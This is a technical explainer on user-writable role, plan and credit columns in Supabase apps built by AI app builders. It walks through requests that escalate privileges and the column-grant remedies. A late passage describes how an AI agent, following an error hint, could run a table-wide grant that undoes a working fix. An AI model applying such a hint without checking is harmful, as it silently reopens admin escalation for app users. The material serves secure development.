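# User-writable role and admin columns in Supabase and Firebase apps built by AI coding tools

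## How these apps let the browser write to the database

A backend-as-a-service is a hosted database that comes with user login and an automatic web interface, so code running in a visitor's browser can read and write the data directly. Supabase, which builds on the open-source database Postgres, and Google's Firebase are well-known examples. With either one, developers don't have to write and run their own server program. Rules inside the database must instead control what each user may change. One mistake in those rules lets people who may edit their own profile also edit the field that makes them an administrator or a paying customer.

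AI app builders, which generate a working app from a description in ordinary language, now create many of these databases. One builder, Lovable, produces both the part of the app that runs in the browser and the backend, and its built-in backend rests on Supabase's open-source foundation. When a customer requests user accounts or saved bookings, Lovable switches the backend on, sometimes asking first. Customers can also connect their own Supabase project. According to Lovable's *Connect to Supabase* guide, Lovable then designs the tables, writes the SQL (the language that defines and queries them), shows it in the chat for approval and runs it. The customer approving the SQL may well be unable to read it. Bolt, another builder, also creates a database automatically when a project needs one.

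### The example table

Postgres keeps data in tables. A row is one record, here one user, and a column is one kind of fact about every record. A typical generated app has a table like this one:

```sql
create table profiles (
  id uuid primary key,
  display_name text,
  bio text,
  role text default 'user',
  plan text default 'free'
);
```

Two ordinary users have signed up, Ana and Ben. (Real ids are much longer.)

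| id | display_name | bio | role | plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Ana | Potter in Porto | user | free |
| b2 | Ben | Runs a bike shop | user | free |

The app checks `role` before opening the admin pages and `plan` before unlocking paid features. Both are privileged columns because they record what a user may do or has paid for. `display_name` and `bio` don't affect access, and Ana should be able to change them whenever she likes. All four columns are in the same row.

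### What happens when Ana changes her name

When Ana changes her name to "Ana M." on her profile page and presses save, her browser sends the change to the Data API, the web interface that Supabase generates from the database tables. Supabase's *Data REST API* page calls this a two-tier architecture, consisting of the browser and the database. A three-tier architecture would put the developer's own server between them. If the developer later adds a `credits` column to a table, the Data API will include it automatically.

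Supabase's *Architecture* page shows the parts involved. A gateway receives the request and passes it to PostgREST, an open-source web server that turns web requests into SQL, and PostgREST passes it to Postgres. Ana's request looks roughly like this:

```
PATCH /rest/v1/profiles?id=eq.a1
apikey: sb_publishable_...
Authorization: Bearer (Ana's login token)

{"display_name": "Ana M."}
```

`PATCH` means update. The part after the question mark selects the rows, and the last line names the columns to change and their new values. That is the whole format for updates in PostgREST's *Tables and Views* documentation, and the sender writes all of it. The profile page sends one column name, but anyone can use the browser's developer tools to send a different one. For inserts, PostgREST has a `columns` setting that makes it ignore any field in the body that it doesn't list, but this gives no protection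 because the sender controls that setting too, as part of the request.

The `apikey` line carries the publishable key, which identifies the app, not the person using it. The key is public by design and ships in the page's code. Supabase's *API keys* guide warns that anyone can retrieve it, so it offers no protection against someone who inspects the app's traffic. Older projects use the `anon` key for the same purpose, but Supabase is retiring that format by the end of 2026.

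The login token on the next line identifies Ana. Supabase's login service issued it when she signed in, and according to Supabase's *Securing your data* guide, the client library attaches it to her requests automatically. The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a cryptographically signed list of claims, which are statements about the user such as her id or a role. Ana can read her own token, but if she alters a claim, the signature no longer matches and PostgREST rejects the token.

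PostgREST establishes who is calling, but its *Authentication* page states that "all authorization happens in the database". PostgREST connects to Postgres through an account with very few rights, then switches to a different Postgres role for the length of one request. A Postgres role is a database account with its own permissions, and the token's role claim names the one to use. On Supabase, a request with the publishable key runs as `anon` if no user is signed in and as `authenticated` if one is.

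Another role, `service_role`, is meant for server-side code and bypasses all row-level security. A request gets this role by sending a secret key, which must never reach a browser. Supabase rejects the newer secret keys when a browser sends them, but an attacker who has copied one can still use it from another tool.

The word "role" has two meanings here. `authenticated` is a Postgres role that every signed-in user has, including Ana, Ben and the app's administrator. The `role` column in `profiles` is ordinary text that the developer (or the app builder) defined, and it has no special meaning in Postgres. If Ana's `role` value were changed to `admin`, her requests would still run as `authenticated`, but the app's pages would treat her as an administrator, and so would any database rule that checks the column.

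After the switch of role, PostgREST runs the update inside a transaction, a group of statements that succeed or fail together, as PostgREST's *Transactions* page describes. Supabase's *Server* documentation has the SQL for a companion tool that works the same way. With Ana's edit filled in and the claims cut short, it comes to this:

```sql
begin;
select set_config('request.jwt.claims',
  '{"sub": "a1", "role": "authenticated"}', true);
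set local role authenticated;
update profiles set display_name = 'Ana M.' where id = 'a1';
commit;
```

The `set_config` line stores Ana's claims where the database rules can read them. A rule can then call `auth.uid()` to get the id of the user making the request.

### Grants, then policies

Postgres checks permissions in two layers before it changes anything. It first checks grants, which permit a role to run an operation, such as an update, on a table or on named columns. It then applies row-level security (RLS), which uses rules called policies to decide which rows a request may read or change. Supabase's *Securing your API* guide recommends both layers for everything the Data API exposes. Supabase's *Row Level Security* guide warns that on a table without RLS, any role with a grant can read and write every row.

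Suppose `authenticated` has a grant to update `profiles`, and the table has an own-row update policy, which lets a signed-in user update the row whose id matches their own. Ana's edit passes both checks, and Postgres saves the new name. If Ben sends the same request for row `a1`, the grant allows the update but the policy matches no row, so nothing changes and he gets an empty result. Without the grant, he would get a "permission denied" error. A developer can therefore tell from the response whether the grant or the policy blocked a request.

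Until this year, Supabase projects with default settings automatically gave `anon`, `authenticated` and `service_role` permission to select, insert, update and delete in every new table in the `public` schema, where an app's tables are normally kept. In April, Supabase (2026) announced the end of that default. New projects began to require explicit grants from May 30, in a gradual rollout. The company set October 30 as the date for existing projects, whose existing tables keep their current grants. Supabase said that a human reviewed each change to the tables when it launched, but that AI tools and scripts now create tables too, often with nobody checking.

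This is an improvement for tables the browser should never access, but it does much less for `profiles`. An app with an edit-profile page needs an update grant on that table, and Supabase's example statement for signed-in users covers the whole table, which here would include the `role` and `plan` columns.

### The handler that is no longer there

In a conventional web app Ana's browser never talks to the database. It talks to a server program, and a piece of that program called a handler deals with profile edits. In JavaScript it might look like this:

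```js
app.patch("/profile", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const { display_name, bio } = req.body;
  await db.query(
    "update profiles set display_name = $1, bio = $2 where id = $3",
    [display_name, bio, req.user.id]
  );
  res.sendStatus(204);
});
```

The handler copies two fields from the request and ignores the rest, so if Ana adds `"role": "admin"` to what her browser sends, her role doesn't change. Whoever wrote this code may never have thought about attackers. They listed the form's fields because the update statement needed a list, and that list also stopped users from changing other columns through this handler.

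With the Data API, no developer writes that list. The sender chooses the column names in the request, and only the database's own rules limit what the request can change. Supabase presents this as a strength, since policies are "enforced by the database itself, not in brittle middleware code". That is partly right, because a rule in the database applies to every client that goes through the Data API, while a developer with forty handlers could forget a check in any of them. But moving the rules to the database only helps if developers move all of them. An own-row update policy reproduces the handler's `where id = $3` condition. Limiting updates to `display_name` and `bio` needs a separate rule, which is easy to leave out because it didn't look like a rule in the old code.

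Developers can still put a server between the browser and the database. Supabase offers small server-side programs called Edge Functions, and an owner whose app needs only these can turn the Data API off. Real Python reports that since May 2026 new Lovable projects have started from a template that renders pages on a server. But while the Data API is on and the `authenticated` role has its grants, a user with the publishable key and a login token can still call the API directly, however the app's own pages fetch their data.

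Firebase's main database, Firestore, stores documents made of fields instead of rows and columns. It checks every request from a web or mobile app against security rules that the developer writes in a separate rules language, according to Google Cloud's *Getting started with security rules* guide. For browser requests, these rules do the job that grants and policies do in Supabase. Google's access-management system controls requests from server programs, according to Firebase's *Secure data in Cloud Firestore* page.

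### An old flaw with several names

Security people knew about this problem, called mass assignment, long before Supabase existed. It occurs when an update accepts whatever fields the client sends, including ones the client should not control. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software flaws, lists it as CWE-915, "Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes". OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, included it as Mass Assignment in its 2019 ranking of API risks. In the 2023 edition, OWASP merged it with a related flaw, responses that return too many fields, under the name Broken Object Property Level Authorization. The name refers to cases where a user has a right to an object but not to one of its properties.

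The best-known early case dates from March 2012. Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework, made it easy to copy every field of a submitted form into a database record in one step. Egor Homakov, a developer who had been arguing with the Rails maintainers that this default was dangerous, demonstrated the danger on GitHub, which ran on Rails. He added a field to GitHub's form for updating public keys, which let him attach his own key to the Rails project's account. He then used that key to push a file into the Rails source code. The next major version of Rails required developers to name the fields a form may change.

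That was fourteen years ago, and the flaw still turns up in hand-written servers. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which organizations send requests to many different language models. VulnCheck's *LiteLLM < 1.83.10 Privilege Escalation via User Update* (2026), the public record for vulnerability CVE-2026-47102, describes a `/user/update` endpoint that correctly limited users to their own account but did not limit which fields they could change. A user who could reach it could set `user_role` to `proxy_admin` and gain control of all users, teams, keys and models, along with everyone's prompt history. Only some users could reach the endpoint, including organization administrators, who had access as a normal part of their job and could make themselves administrators of the whole system without a second flaw. Fenix Qiao of Obsidian Security found the vulnerability, which VulnCheck scored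 8.7 out of 10 for severity, and version 1.83.10 fixed it.

Putting a server between the browser and the database does not guarantee protection. LiteLLM's handler restricted which rows a user could change, but it had no list of permitted fields to restrict which columns they could change.

The same record shows why cases like this are hard to count. VulnCheck filed the flaw under CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization, while Red Hat, in its own entry, filed it under CWE-915, so a search for either number alone can miss cases. Red Hat advised anyone who could not update immediately to let only trusted administrators reach the endpoint. That restriction would not work for `profiles`, because Ana needs the same endpoint to change her display name.

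## Why permission to update your own row includes the role column

The flaw needs only a table and one policy that looks correct. These rules for the `profiles` table let signed-in users view every profile and edit their own:

```sql
alter table profiles enable row level security;
grant select, update on table profiles to authenticated;

create policy "Signed-in users can view profiles"
on profiles for select to authenticated
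using ( true );

create policy "Users can update their own profile"
on profiles for update to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = id )
with check ( (select auth.uid()) = id );
```

The grant covers every column. The select policy lets members see each other's profiles, and Supabase explains that updates don't work without a select policy. The last statement is the own-row update policy, which has two identical conditions. Postgres applies the USING condition to the existing row and the WITH CHECK condition to the row as it would look after the update. In both, `auth.uid()` is the id in the sender's login token.

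### Three updates, step by step

Suppose Ana sends these:

```sql
-- 1. her own bio
update profiles set bio = 'Potter in Lisbon' where id = 'a1';

-- 2. Ben's bio
update profiles set bio = 'Shop closed' where id = 'b2';

-- 3. her own role
update profiles set role = 'admin' where id = 'a1';
```

Postgres works through the checks from left to right:

| Update | Grant | USING (existing row) | WITH CHECK (resulting row) | Result |
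|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana's bio | passes | a1 = a1, true | a1 = a1, true | saved |
| 2. Ben's bio | passes | a1 = b2, false | never runs | no row changes, no error |
| 3. Ana's role | passes | a1 = a1, true | a1 = a1, true | saved |

In the second update, USING filters out Ben's row before there is a new version to check. The same thing happens in an example from the PostgreSQL manual's *Row Security Policies*, where an ordinary user called Alice tries to rename the administrator and gets the reply `UPDATE 0`, meaning that no rows changed.

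The third update passes because nothing in the rules mentions `role`. The grant covers the whole table, and both conditions compare Ana's id with the row's id. The update changes neither id, so the rules treat it the same as update 1. Supabase's *Column Level Security* guide describes a similar policy on a table of posts as giving the owner full access to update the row, "including all of the columns". Through the Data API, Ana only has to send the request her profile page already makes, with `{"role": "admin"}` as the last line.

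WITH CHECK does prevent Ana from changing her row's `id` to `b2`. USING would pass because the existing row is hers, but WITH CHECK would fail because the resulting row would not be. The failure raises error 42501, the same code as a missing grant, but with a different message. Postgres runs this test before it checks other constraints, so Ana would see a policy error rather than a duplicate id error. The policy guarantees that any row Ana edits is hers both before and after the edit.

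That is enough for some tables. The `profiles` table in Supabase's row-level security guide has only an id, a user id and an avatar address, and the owner may freely change the avatar. But if somebody later runs `alter table profiles add column role text default 'user'`, the unchanged policy lets every user choose their own role. The guide's fourteen sample tests, which cover a signed-out visitor, the owner and another user, would all still pass.

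### Adding WITH CHECK does not fix it

Many own-row policies have no WITH CHECK condition, and a common diagnosis of the writable role column is that the developer forgot it. In a help thread titled *Protected columns?*, a newcomer to Supabase posted one such policy for a table holding usernames and email addresses. Its only condition was `using (auth.uid() = id)`.

The newcomer correctly suspected that users could edit any column of their profile, but the missing WITH CHECK condition isn't the reason. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* (2026), when an update policy has no WITH CHECK, Postgres uses the USING condition for both tests. This policy would leave every cell in the table above unchanged. Adding `with check (auth.uid() = id)` would not change how the policy behaves.

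A hasty fix can leave the policy weaker than it was with no WITH CHECK. `with check (true)` replaces the reused ownership test with one that always passes. Because members can view every profile, Ana could then change her row's id to a different one.

A WITH CHECK condition can restrict other columns if it names them. The PostgreSQL example is a table of system accounts where users may edit their own row, but the `shell` column (the program that starts when they log in) must hold one of five approved values. When Alice tries `/bin/xx`, she gets an error. The equivalent for `profiles` would be:

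```sql
with check ( (select auth.uid()) = id and role = 'user' )
```

This stops Ana's third update, but it also stops the app's real administrator from editing her own bio, because her role would still be `admin` after the update. Postgres checks the condition against the proposed contents of the row, not the original, so it requires the role to be `user`, when the developer wanted to require that the role stay the same. A matching condition on `plan` would stop every paying customer from saving changes on the profile page. Developers can write conditions that compare old and new values, but those take more care.

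In addition to the policy, the manual's example grants ordinary users permission to update only five named columns, which do not include the numeric user and group ids. Someone who copies the own-row policy without that grant leaves out the column restriction.

### Creating a row with the role already set

The `role` column defaults to `'user'` only when an insert omits the column, so the default by itself doesn't stop someone from creating an account with a different role.

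Signing up with Supabase creates a login account in a separate table. The app must then create the matching row in `profiles`, and some apps do this from the browser, using a policy like this one:

```sql
grant insert on table profiles to authenticated;

create policy "Users can create their own profile"
on profiles for insert to authenticated
with check ( (select auth.uid()) = id );
```

Go back to the moment when Ben has signed up but has no profile row. Before the app's own code creates one, he sends this:

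```sql
insert into profiles (id, display_name, role)
values ('b2', 'Ben', 'admin');
```

An insert has no existing row, so insert policies have no USING condition. WITH CHECK compares b2 with b2, and because they match, Postgres saves the row. Ben has made himself an administrator through an insert, so guarding only updates would not have stopped him.

In other apps, a trigger creates the row at signup, so Ben's own insert fails because the primary key allows only one row per id. But the standard profile policies in Supabase's guide let users delete their own row as well as create, read and update it. If the app uses all four, Ben can delete his row and insert a new one with the role he wants, unless rows in other tables depend on the old one and block the deletion.

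There is also the upsert, an insert that turns into an update if a row with the same key already exists. Apps like it because one "save profile" button can then serve new and existing users. In Supabase's browser library it is a single call, with the primary key among the values:

```js
await supabase.from("profiles").upsert({ id: "a1", role: "admin" });
```

When Ana upserts her existing row, Postgres tests the proposed row against the insert policy, the existing row against the update policy's USING condition, and the final row against that policy's WITH CHECK condition. All three tests compare ids, and she passes them all. An ordinary update doesn't use the insert policy, and it silently skips a row that fails the USING test, whereas an upsert raises an error.

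Until November 2025, the official Postgres documentation wrongly said that insert policies are checked only if an upsert ends up adding a row. Postgres developer Dean Rasheed (2025) corrected the text in *pgsql: doc: Improve description of RLS policies* to say that Postgres checks these policies for every row proposed for insertion, whatever happens to it afterwards. In December, a user reported as a bug that an upsert needed an insert policy even though it finished as an update. Rasheed (2025) replied in *Re: BUG #19359* that the database was behaving correctly and the old text was misleading. A developer whose profile page saves by upsert therefore has to add an insert policy, even if a trigger has already created everyone's row. Any rule about `role` has to cover inserts as well as updates.

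### How one value opens other tables

Changing `role` matters because other rules depend on it. Suppose the app also has a table of invoices, which only administrators may read in full:

```sql
create policy "Admins can read all invoices"
on invoices for select to authenticated
using (
  exists (
    select 1 from profiles
    where profiles.id = (select auth.uid())
      and profiles.role = 'admin'
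  )
);
```

This policy looks up the sender's row and checks the role stored there. After Ana's third update, that role is `admin`, so her next request returns every invoice. She doesn't have to sign in again, because Postgres reads the current value each time. The same happens on any other table whose policies use this lookup. A reviewer who read only the invoices policy would find no fault in it, because the weak rule is on a different table.

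Developers often move such a lookup into a security definer function, which runs with its owner's permissions. This avoids the errors Postgres raises when policies read each other's tables in a circle, and it can make the check faster. But the stored value is no more trustworthy, so a function called `is_admin()` that reads `profiles.role` will return true for Ana.

PostgreSQL's manual has an example in which ordinary users cannot change the value that the policies check. One table holds each user's privilege level, and another holds secrets, each marked with the level needed to read it. A user called Mallory has level 2, and the most sensitive secret requires level 5. Mallory can read the table of levels, but only the administrator can write to it. If she could update her own row, she could set her level to 5 and read every secret. The manual also describes a timing flaw in this design.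 If the administrator lowers Mallory's level and rewrites a secret in one transaction, a query that she runs at the same time can return the new text, because Postgres checks her old level.

The damage can come back to `profiles` too. Many apps let administrators edit other people's profiles:

```sql
create policy "Admins can update any profile"
on profiles for update to authenticated
using ( private.is_admin() );
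```

If Ana now repeats update 2, which failed earlier, it succeeds. She can change Ben's bio, role and plan, or take away the real administrator's role.

Her requests still run as `authenticated`, so she cannot switch off row-level security or alter the tables, the way someone with the secret key or the database password might. She gets only the access that the app's policies, functions and server code give to a user whose role is `admin`. That may range from one page of statistics in a small app to every customer's records in another.

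### What the different columns are worth

Not every privileged column does the same harm:

| Column | Ana writes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| `role`, `is_admin` | `'admin'`, `true` | every rule that reads the column treats her as an administrator |
| `plan` | `'pro'` | she gets the paid features without paying |
| `credits` | `1000000` | she gets whatever credits buy, and the owner may have to pay for it |
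| `is_blocked` | `false` | she lifts her own ban |
| payout account id | a different account | the app sends money due to that row somewhere else |

A false `plan` value affects one account and costs the app's owner one subscription, but it can last a long time. Ana never had a subscription with the payment company, so no failed payment or cancellation will arrive to correct the value. A false `credits` balance can cost more, particularly if each credit covers a call to a third-party AI model that the owner pays for. Ana can refill the balance whenever it runs out.

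A banned user has a reason to change `is_blocked` and can still do so. A ban stored in `profiles` doesn't disable the login account, so the user can still get a valid token and send the update that removes the ban.

By changing the payout column on her own row, Ana would mostly be redirecting money that was already hers, though she might skip an identity check that the app performs when sellers register an account. The danger is greater when several people share one seller's row, or when Ana can also make herself an administrator and edit other sellers' rows.

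*I Audited Three Vibe Coded Products in a Single Day*, by heavymemory, describes a live marketplace taking real payments through Stripe, where any logged-in user could become an administrator and hijack the payment routing with a single request. The auditor had only signed up as a normal user and opened the browser's developer tools. In a second product, leftover development endpoints let anyone mark themselves as a paying user and take unlimited credits. This was a different flaw, but it had the same effect as letting users write to the `plan` and `credits` columns.

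The risk of a user-writable column depends on which code reads it. RapidDev publishes a prompt for building a marketplace in Lovable that puts `role`, `stripe_account_id` and `payouts_enabled` in `profiles` and specifies "own row read/write". It also specifies that this table is only for display and that the role used for access decisions lives in the login token. If the generated app follows that instruction everywhere, users who edit their own `role` change only a label on a page. But if one generated policy reads `profiles.role` instead, they can gain access by editing it. The two payout columns need the same check, because any payment code that reads them from `profiles` relies on values the user can change.

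### Why hiding the field or the page doesn't help

Ana's profile page has no box for `role`, and the app shows her no link to the admin pages, but neither affects the third update because she isn't using the form. She can easily find the column name, since the select policy lets her request her whole row, which includes `role: "user"`. If she couldn't read that column, she would have to guess its name, but `role` and `is_admin` are easy to guess.

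Hiding the admin page fails for a related reason. The page's code may check the role and send ordinary users away, but that check runs in Ana's browser, where she can alter it. If she forces the page open while her stored role is still `user`, she should see an empty screen, because the policy on `invoices` returns no rows. If she changes the stored role first, she doesn't need to alter the page's code, because the app will open the page and the database will return the invoices.

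Checking the browser code has similar limits. React Doctor, a tool that looks for faults in apps built with the React library, flags browser code that sends role or owner columns in an insert, update or upsert, since users can forge them. The rule helps spot a sign-up form that submits its own `role: "user"`. But it would not flag a profile page that sends only `display_name` and `bio`, even if the table behind that page also lets users change their own role.

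### Adding a strict policy beside a loose one

Suppose the developer learns about all this and adds a new policy, without touching the old one:

```sql
create policy "Users cannot change their role"
on profiles for update to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = id )
with check ( (select auth.uid()) = id and role = 'user' );
```

Ana can still make herself an administrator. Policies are permissive unless the developer specifies otherwise, and PostgreSQL combines permissive policies with OR. Her update fails the new policy's condition but meets the old one's, so it goes through. Naming the new policy "Users cannot change their role" has no effect, and adding more permissive policies can't remove access that the old one grants.

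The developer has to remove or rewrite the old policy, or declare the new one `as restrictive`. Postgres combines restrictive policies with AND, so an update must satisfy all of them and at least one permissive policy. (A table with only restrictive policies allows nothing.) The restrictive version would stop Ana, but this particular condition would also stop real administrators from updating their own profiles.

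A developer who looks only for policies marked `for update` can miss an old policy written `for all`. That policy covers every operation, so Postgres applies it alongside the update policies when a user sends an update. If its only condition is an ownership test under USING, it also lets users insert and delete their own rows, because Postgres reuses that condition for new rows.

One further case can catch a developer who has removed the loose policy. Suppose the strict policy is now the only own-row rule, but the administrators' policy reads like this:

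```sql
create policy "Admins can update any profile"
on profiles for update to authenticated
using ( private.is_admin() )
with check ( true );
```

Postgres combines the policies' USING conditions separately from their WITH CHECK conditions, so the `true` in the administrators' WITH CHECK also applies to people who haven't passed `is_admin()`. Ana's existing row passes the own-row policy's USING condition. Her new row, with `role` set to `admin`, fails that policy's WITH CHECK but passes the administrators' one.

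The PostgreSQL manual's example has an administrator policy with `true` in both `using` and `with check`. This is safe there because the policy applies only to a separate Postgres role called `admin`. On Supabase, the app's administrators and ordinary users share the `authenticated` role, so `with check ( true )` applies to Ana too. Leaving it out closes this gap, because Postgres then reuses `private.is_admin()` to check the new row, and Ana fails that check.

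## Column privileges: limiting which columns a signed-in user can write

Policies decide which rows Ana may change. For columns, Postgres has grants, and so far `profiles` has only had the widest kind. `grant update on table profiles to authenticated` is a table-level grant, which covers every column in the table, including any that a developer adds later. A column-level grant names its columns:

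```sql
grant update (display_name, bio) on table profiles to authenticated;
```

PostgreSQL allows grants like this for selecting, inserting and updating. Deleting removes a whole row, so that permission only exists for the table.

According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, a user may perform an operation on a column if they hold the privilege for either that column or its whole table. If `authenticated` already has the table-level grant, the statement above changes nothing, because Ana could already update every column. The developer has to revoke the table-level grant first.

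### The remedy that works

```sql
revoke insert, update on table profiles from anon, authenticated;

grant update (display_name, bio) on table profiles to authenticated;
grant insert (id, display_name, bio) on table profiles to authenticated;
```

The own-row policies don't change. The first line also covers `anon` because signed-out visitors have no reason to write to this table, and Supabase's old defaults gave them the same permissions as signed-in users.

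The order of the grants and the revoke matters because when someone revokes a privilege on a table, Postgres also removes it from each column. If the revoke ran last, Ana couldn't edit anything. The developer would notice, since the profile page would stop working immediately.

Here are Ana's three updates again, with the new grants in place:

| Update | Grant | Own-row policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
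| 1. Ana's bio | passes, `bio` is listed | passes | saved |
| 2. Ben's bio | passes, `bio` is listed | USING is false | no row changes, no error |
| 3. Ana's role | fails, `role` is not listed | never runs | error 42501 |

The third update now produces this:

```
ERROR:  permission denied for table profiles
```

The message includes the table's name but not the column's, which can confuse a developer who has just seen Ana edit her bio in the same table.

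Postgres rejects the whole statement if it sets any column that isn't on the list. If Ana sends a new bio and `"role": "admin"` together, neither change is saved. The handler in the first section instead saved the permitted fields and ignored the rest. Some profile pages load the full row, change one value and send everything back. After this change, those pages will fail for every user, even when the `role` they send matches the stored one, because Postgres checks which columns the statement sets and doesn't compare the values. The page has to send only the fields the user may edit.

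The example table of system accounts in PostgreSQL's manual, `passwd`, combines column grants with a policy that lets users update only their own row, and Alice gets the same three outcomes there. She can change her own `real_name`. When she tries to change the administrator's `real_name`, no rows are updated. When she tries to change `user_name`, a column she hasn't been granted permission to update, she gets the error "permission denied for table passwd".

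### Inserts, upserts and deletes

The insert grant stops Ben from creating his profile with `role` set to `admin`. He can set only `id`, `display_name` and `bio`. Postgres fills the other columns with their defaults, so his row gets `'user'` and `'free'`.

If a trigger creates every profile at signup, the app may not need the insert grant, and leaving it out is simpler. Ordinary users in the `passwd` example can't insert rows either.

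A "save profile" button that uses an upsert will fail with the grants above. The request has to include `id`, and PostgREST builds the update half of an upsert from every column in the request, but users may only insert an `id`, not update one. The developer can switch the button to an ordinary update or add `id` to the update grant. Adding `id` is safe as long as the own-row policy still checks the resulting row, since Ana can then only set her `id` to the value it already has.

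A smaller gap remains if the developer has added a policy that lets users delete their own profile, after which they can create a new one. Ben can no longer choose his role this way, but he can reset every privileged column to its default. Resetting `role` or `plan` gains him nothing, but resetting `is_blocked` to its default of `false` lifts his ban, and resetting `credits` to its default of `20` refills his welcome credits as often as he likes. An app with columns like these should also revoke delete on `profiles` and handle account deletion on the server.

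Users can also bypass column grants through a view. Suppose a view called `member_cards` shows `id`, `display_name` and `plan` from `profiles`. Postgres lets users update a table through a simple view like this if they have an update grant on the view, and Supabase's automatic grants included views. By default, Postgres then checks the view owner's permissions on `profiles`, not the signed-in user's. The view's owner usually also owns the table, and table owners normally bypass row-level security, so the user could set anybody's plan. The developer can prevent this by revoking write access to the view, or by creating it with `security_invoker = true`, which makes Postgres check the user's own permissions.

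### The revoke that does nothing

The obvious way to protect one column is much shorter:

```sql
revoke update (role) on table profiles from authenticated;
```

Postgres accepts this and returns `REVOKE`, as it does when a revoke succeeds. If the table-level grant is still there, Ana can still make herself an administrator.

Postgres keeps one list of permissions for the table and a separate list for each column. A revoke can only delete entries from these lists. It can't add an entry that forbids something, so there is no way to record "every column except `role`". Here the list for `role` was already empty, so the revoke deletes nothing, and the table's list still allows updates to every column. When Ana sends her update, Postgres finds the permission in the table's list and doesn't require one for the column.

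PostgreSQL's *REVOKE* page states that when a role has privileges on a table, "revoking the same privileges from individual columns will have no effect". The *GRANT* page adds that granting a privilege at the table level and then revoking it for one column "will not do ...".

The sentence in *REVOKE* is there because people kept misunderstanding column revokes. Berkus (2012) proposed it in *Add remark about column privileges to clarify* after asking around in a PostgreSQL chat channel. Most who answered were unclear about how column revokes work, including some who had used Postgres for years. Another developer, Peter Eisentraut, added the sentence to the manual with small changes. It was only a quick poll, but if experienced users misread the command, it's not surprising that others do.

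The mistake also appears in published security advice. SystAgProject, in *The 12 Security Issues I Keep Finding in Vibe-Coded Apps*, lists faults that turned up when the author ran an audit tool on a small set of public apps built with Lovable, Bolt and similar products. Item 6 is the user-writable plan column, here called `subscription_tier`. The diagnosis is right: the policy lets users update their own row, so any user can open the browser console and set the column to `pro`. This is the fix:

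```sql
REVOKE UPDATE(subscription_tier) ON profiles FROM authenticated;
```

The checklist doesn't mention the table-level grant, which such a Supabase table would normally have. A developer who follows item 6 would see the command succeed and cross it off, but users could still get the Pro plan for free. Retrying the attack would expose the problem in a few seconds.

Item 5 recommends preventing users from updating the `role` column but gives no SQL. A user who can insert a profile with `role: "user"` can usually insert one with `role: "admin"`, so the item understates the risk when it says that a sign-up form inserting the profile from the browser isn't the problem. The item's fix, creating the row in a trigger, helps only if the developer also removes users' permission to insert.

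### The example in Supabase's own guide

Supabase's column-security guide contains both the remedy and the mistake. It first explains that a table-level privilege stays in effect when someone revokes the column-level one. It then gives the correct pair of statements for a table of posts, revoking update on the table and granting it on `title` and `content`. After that it shows how to lock the title as well:

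```sql
revoke update (title) on table public.posts from authenticated;
```

At that point the statement works, because the table-level grant has gone and `title` has a grant of its own to remove.

Further down, the guide has a complete migration, a file of SQL that sets up or changes a database. It creates `posts`, adds an own-row update policy, and ends with the same revoke on `title`. According to the guide, a table has the table-level grant by default, and nothing in this migration removes it, so users can still change their titles. It is easy to copy the revoke without noticing that it only works if an earlier statement has removed that grant.

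Supabase had still not fixed the revoke in its example as of December 1, 2026. The May version also lacked a comma in the `create table` statement, which the company has since added.

The migration has two further problems. It stores `user_id` as text and compares it with `auth.uid()`, which returns a different type, so Postgres will reject the policy until the reader changes one of them. It also never enables row-level security on `posts`, and Postgres ignores a table's policies until row-level security is on. Some Supabase projects have a setting that enables it automatically. On a project without that setting and with the old default grants, anyone with the publishable key could edit every post.

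### Supabase's 2026 change to default grants

The table-level grant has been so common because Supabase used to add it automatically to every new table in the `public` schema. Removing that default was part of a longer tightening. In February, Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) announced that the public key would no longer retrieve a project's API description, and named default table grants among the improvements to come. The grants change then followed in stages:

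| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| April 28 | Developers can turn off automatic grants when they create a project |
| May 30 | Automatic grants start to be off by default in new projects, over a few weeks |
| October 30 | Planned date for turning them off in all existing projects |

According to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026), AI agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases. Their unreviewed tables were a main reason for the change. Supabase (2026) also argued that explicit grants are easier to check, because a reviewer or a text search can find them in the migration, and that they let developers give signed-out and signed-in users different permissions.

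The May step took effect. A June 10 change to Supabase's command-line tool turned off automatic exposure locally to match "the new cloud default", according to a build record on Coveralls (2026), a site that tracks software tests.

It is less certain whether the October 30 change took place. Ten days beforehand, Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) reported that it was still on schedule. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, doesn't mention the change being completed or delayed in its entries from October 9 to November 13. It may well have gone ahead without an announcement. Developers can check the default privileges in their own project by following Supabase's instructions.

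The answer makes no difference for an app that already has a `profiles` table, because existing tables keep their grants. If users could change their own role in that table in September, they still could in November unless somebody had fixed it.

A new `profiles` table does start out safe, in the sense that no user can reach it. The profile page will not work either, so the developer (or the agent) has to add a grant. Supabase's announcement suggests this one for signed-in users:

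```sql
grant select, insert, update, delete on public.your_table to authenticated;
```

Run on `profiles`, that restores the table-level grant and the flaw with it.

The error message encourages the same thing. When a grant is missing, PostgREST returns code 42501 with a hint containing the SQL to fix it. In Supabase's published example, a signed-out visitor tries to read a table, and the hint includes `GRANT SELECT ON public.your_table TO anon`.

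Supabase's email to project owners described the hint as "the exact GRANT statement to fix it", and the company wants AI agents to use it to correct themselves. This is convenient for a forgotten grant on a table of blog posts, but for an edit to `profiles`, a hint in the same form would be `GRANT UPDATE ON public.profiles TO authenticated`, which covers every column, including `role` and `plan`.

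The hint could also lead an agent to undo a working fix. Postgres gives the same "permission denied for table" error when a user tries to write one forbidden column. Suppose a developer has set up the column grants correctly, and an agent later writes a page that fails with 42501 because it saves the whole row. If the hint contains a table-level grant and the agent runs it, the page starts working and Ana can become an administrator again. The column grants would still be there, so a reviewer who saw only those in an old migration might think the table was protected.

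Supabase's instructions for reversing the change carry a similar risk. They include a statement that grants select, insert, update and delete on all tables in `public`, which would override any column grants on those tables. The announcement reminds readers to revoke access again on tables they want to keep private, but it doesn't mention tables with column grants.

The new default does make the right version shorter, because a new table has no wide grant to revoke. Since somebody has to write a grant anyway, they can list the columns in it:

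```sql
grant select on table profiles to authenticated;
grant update (display_name, bio) on table profiles to authenticated;
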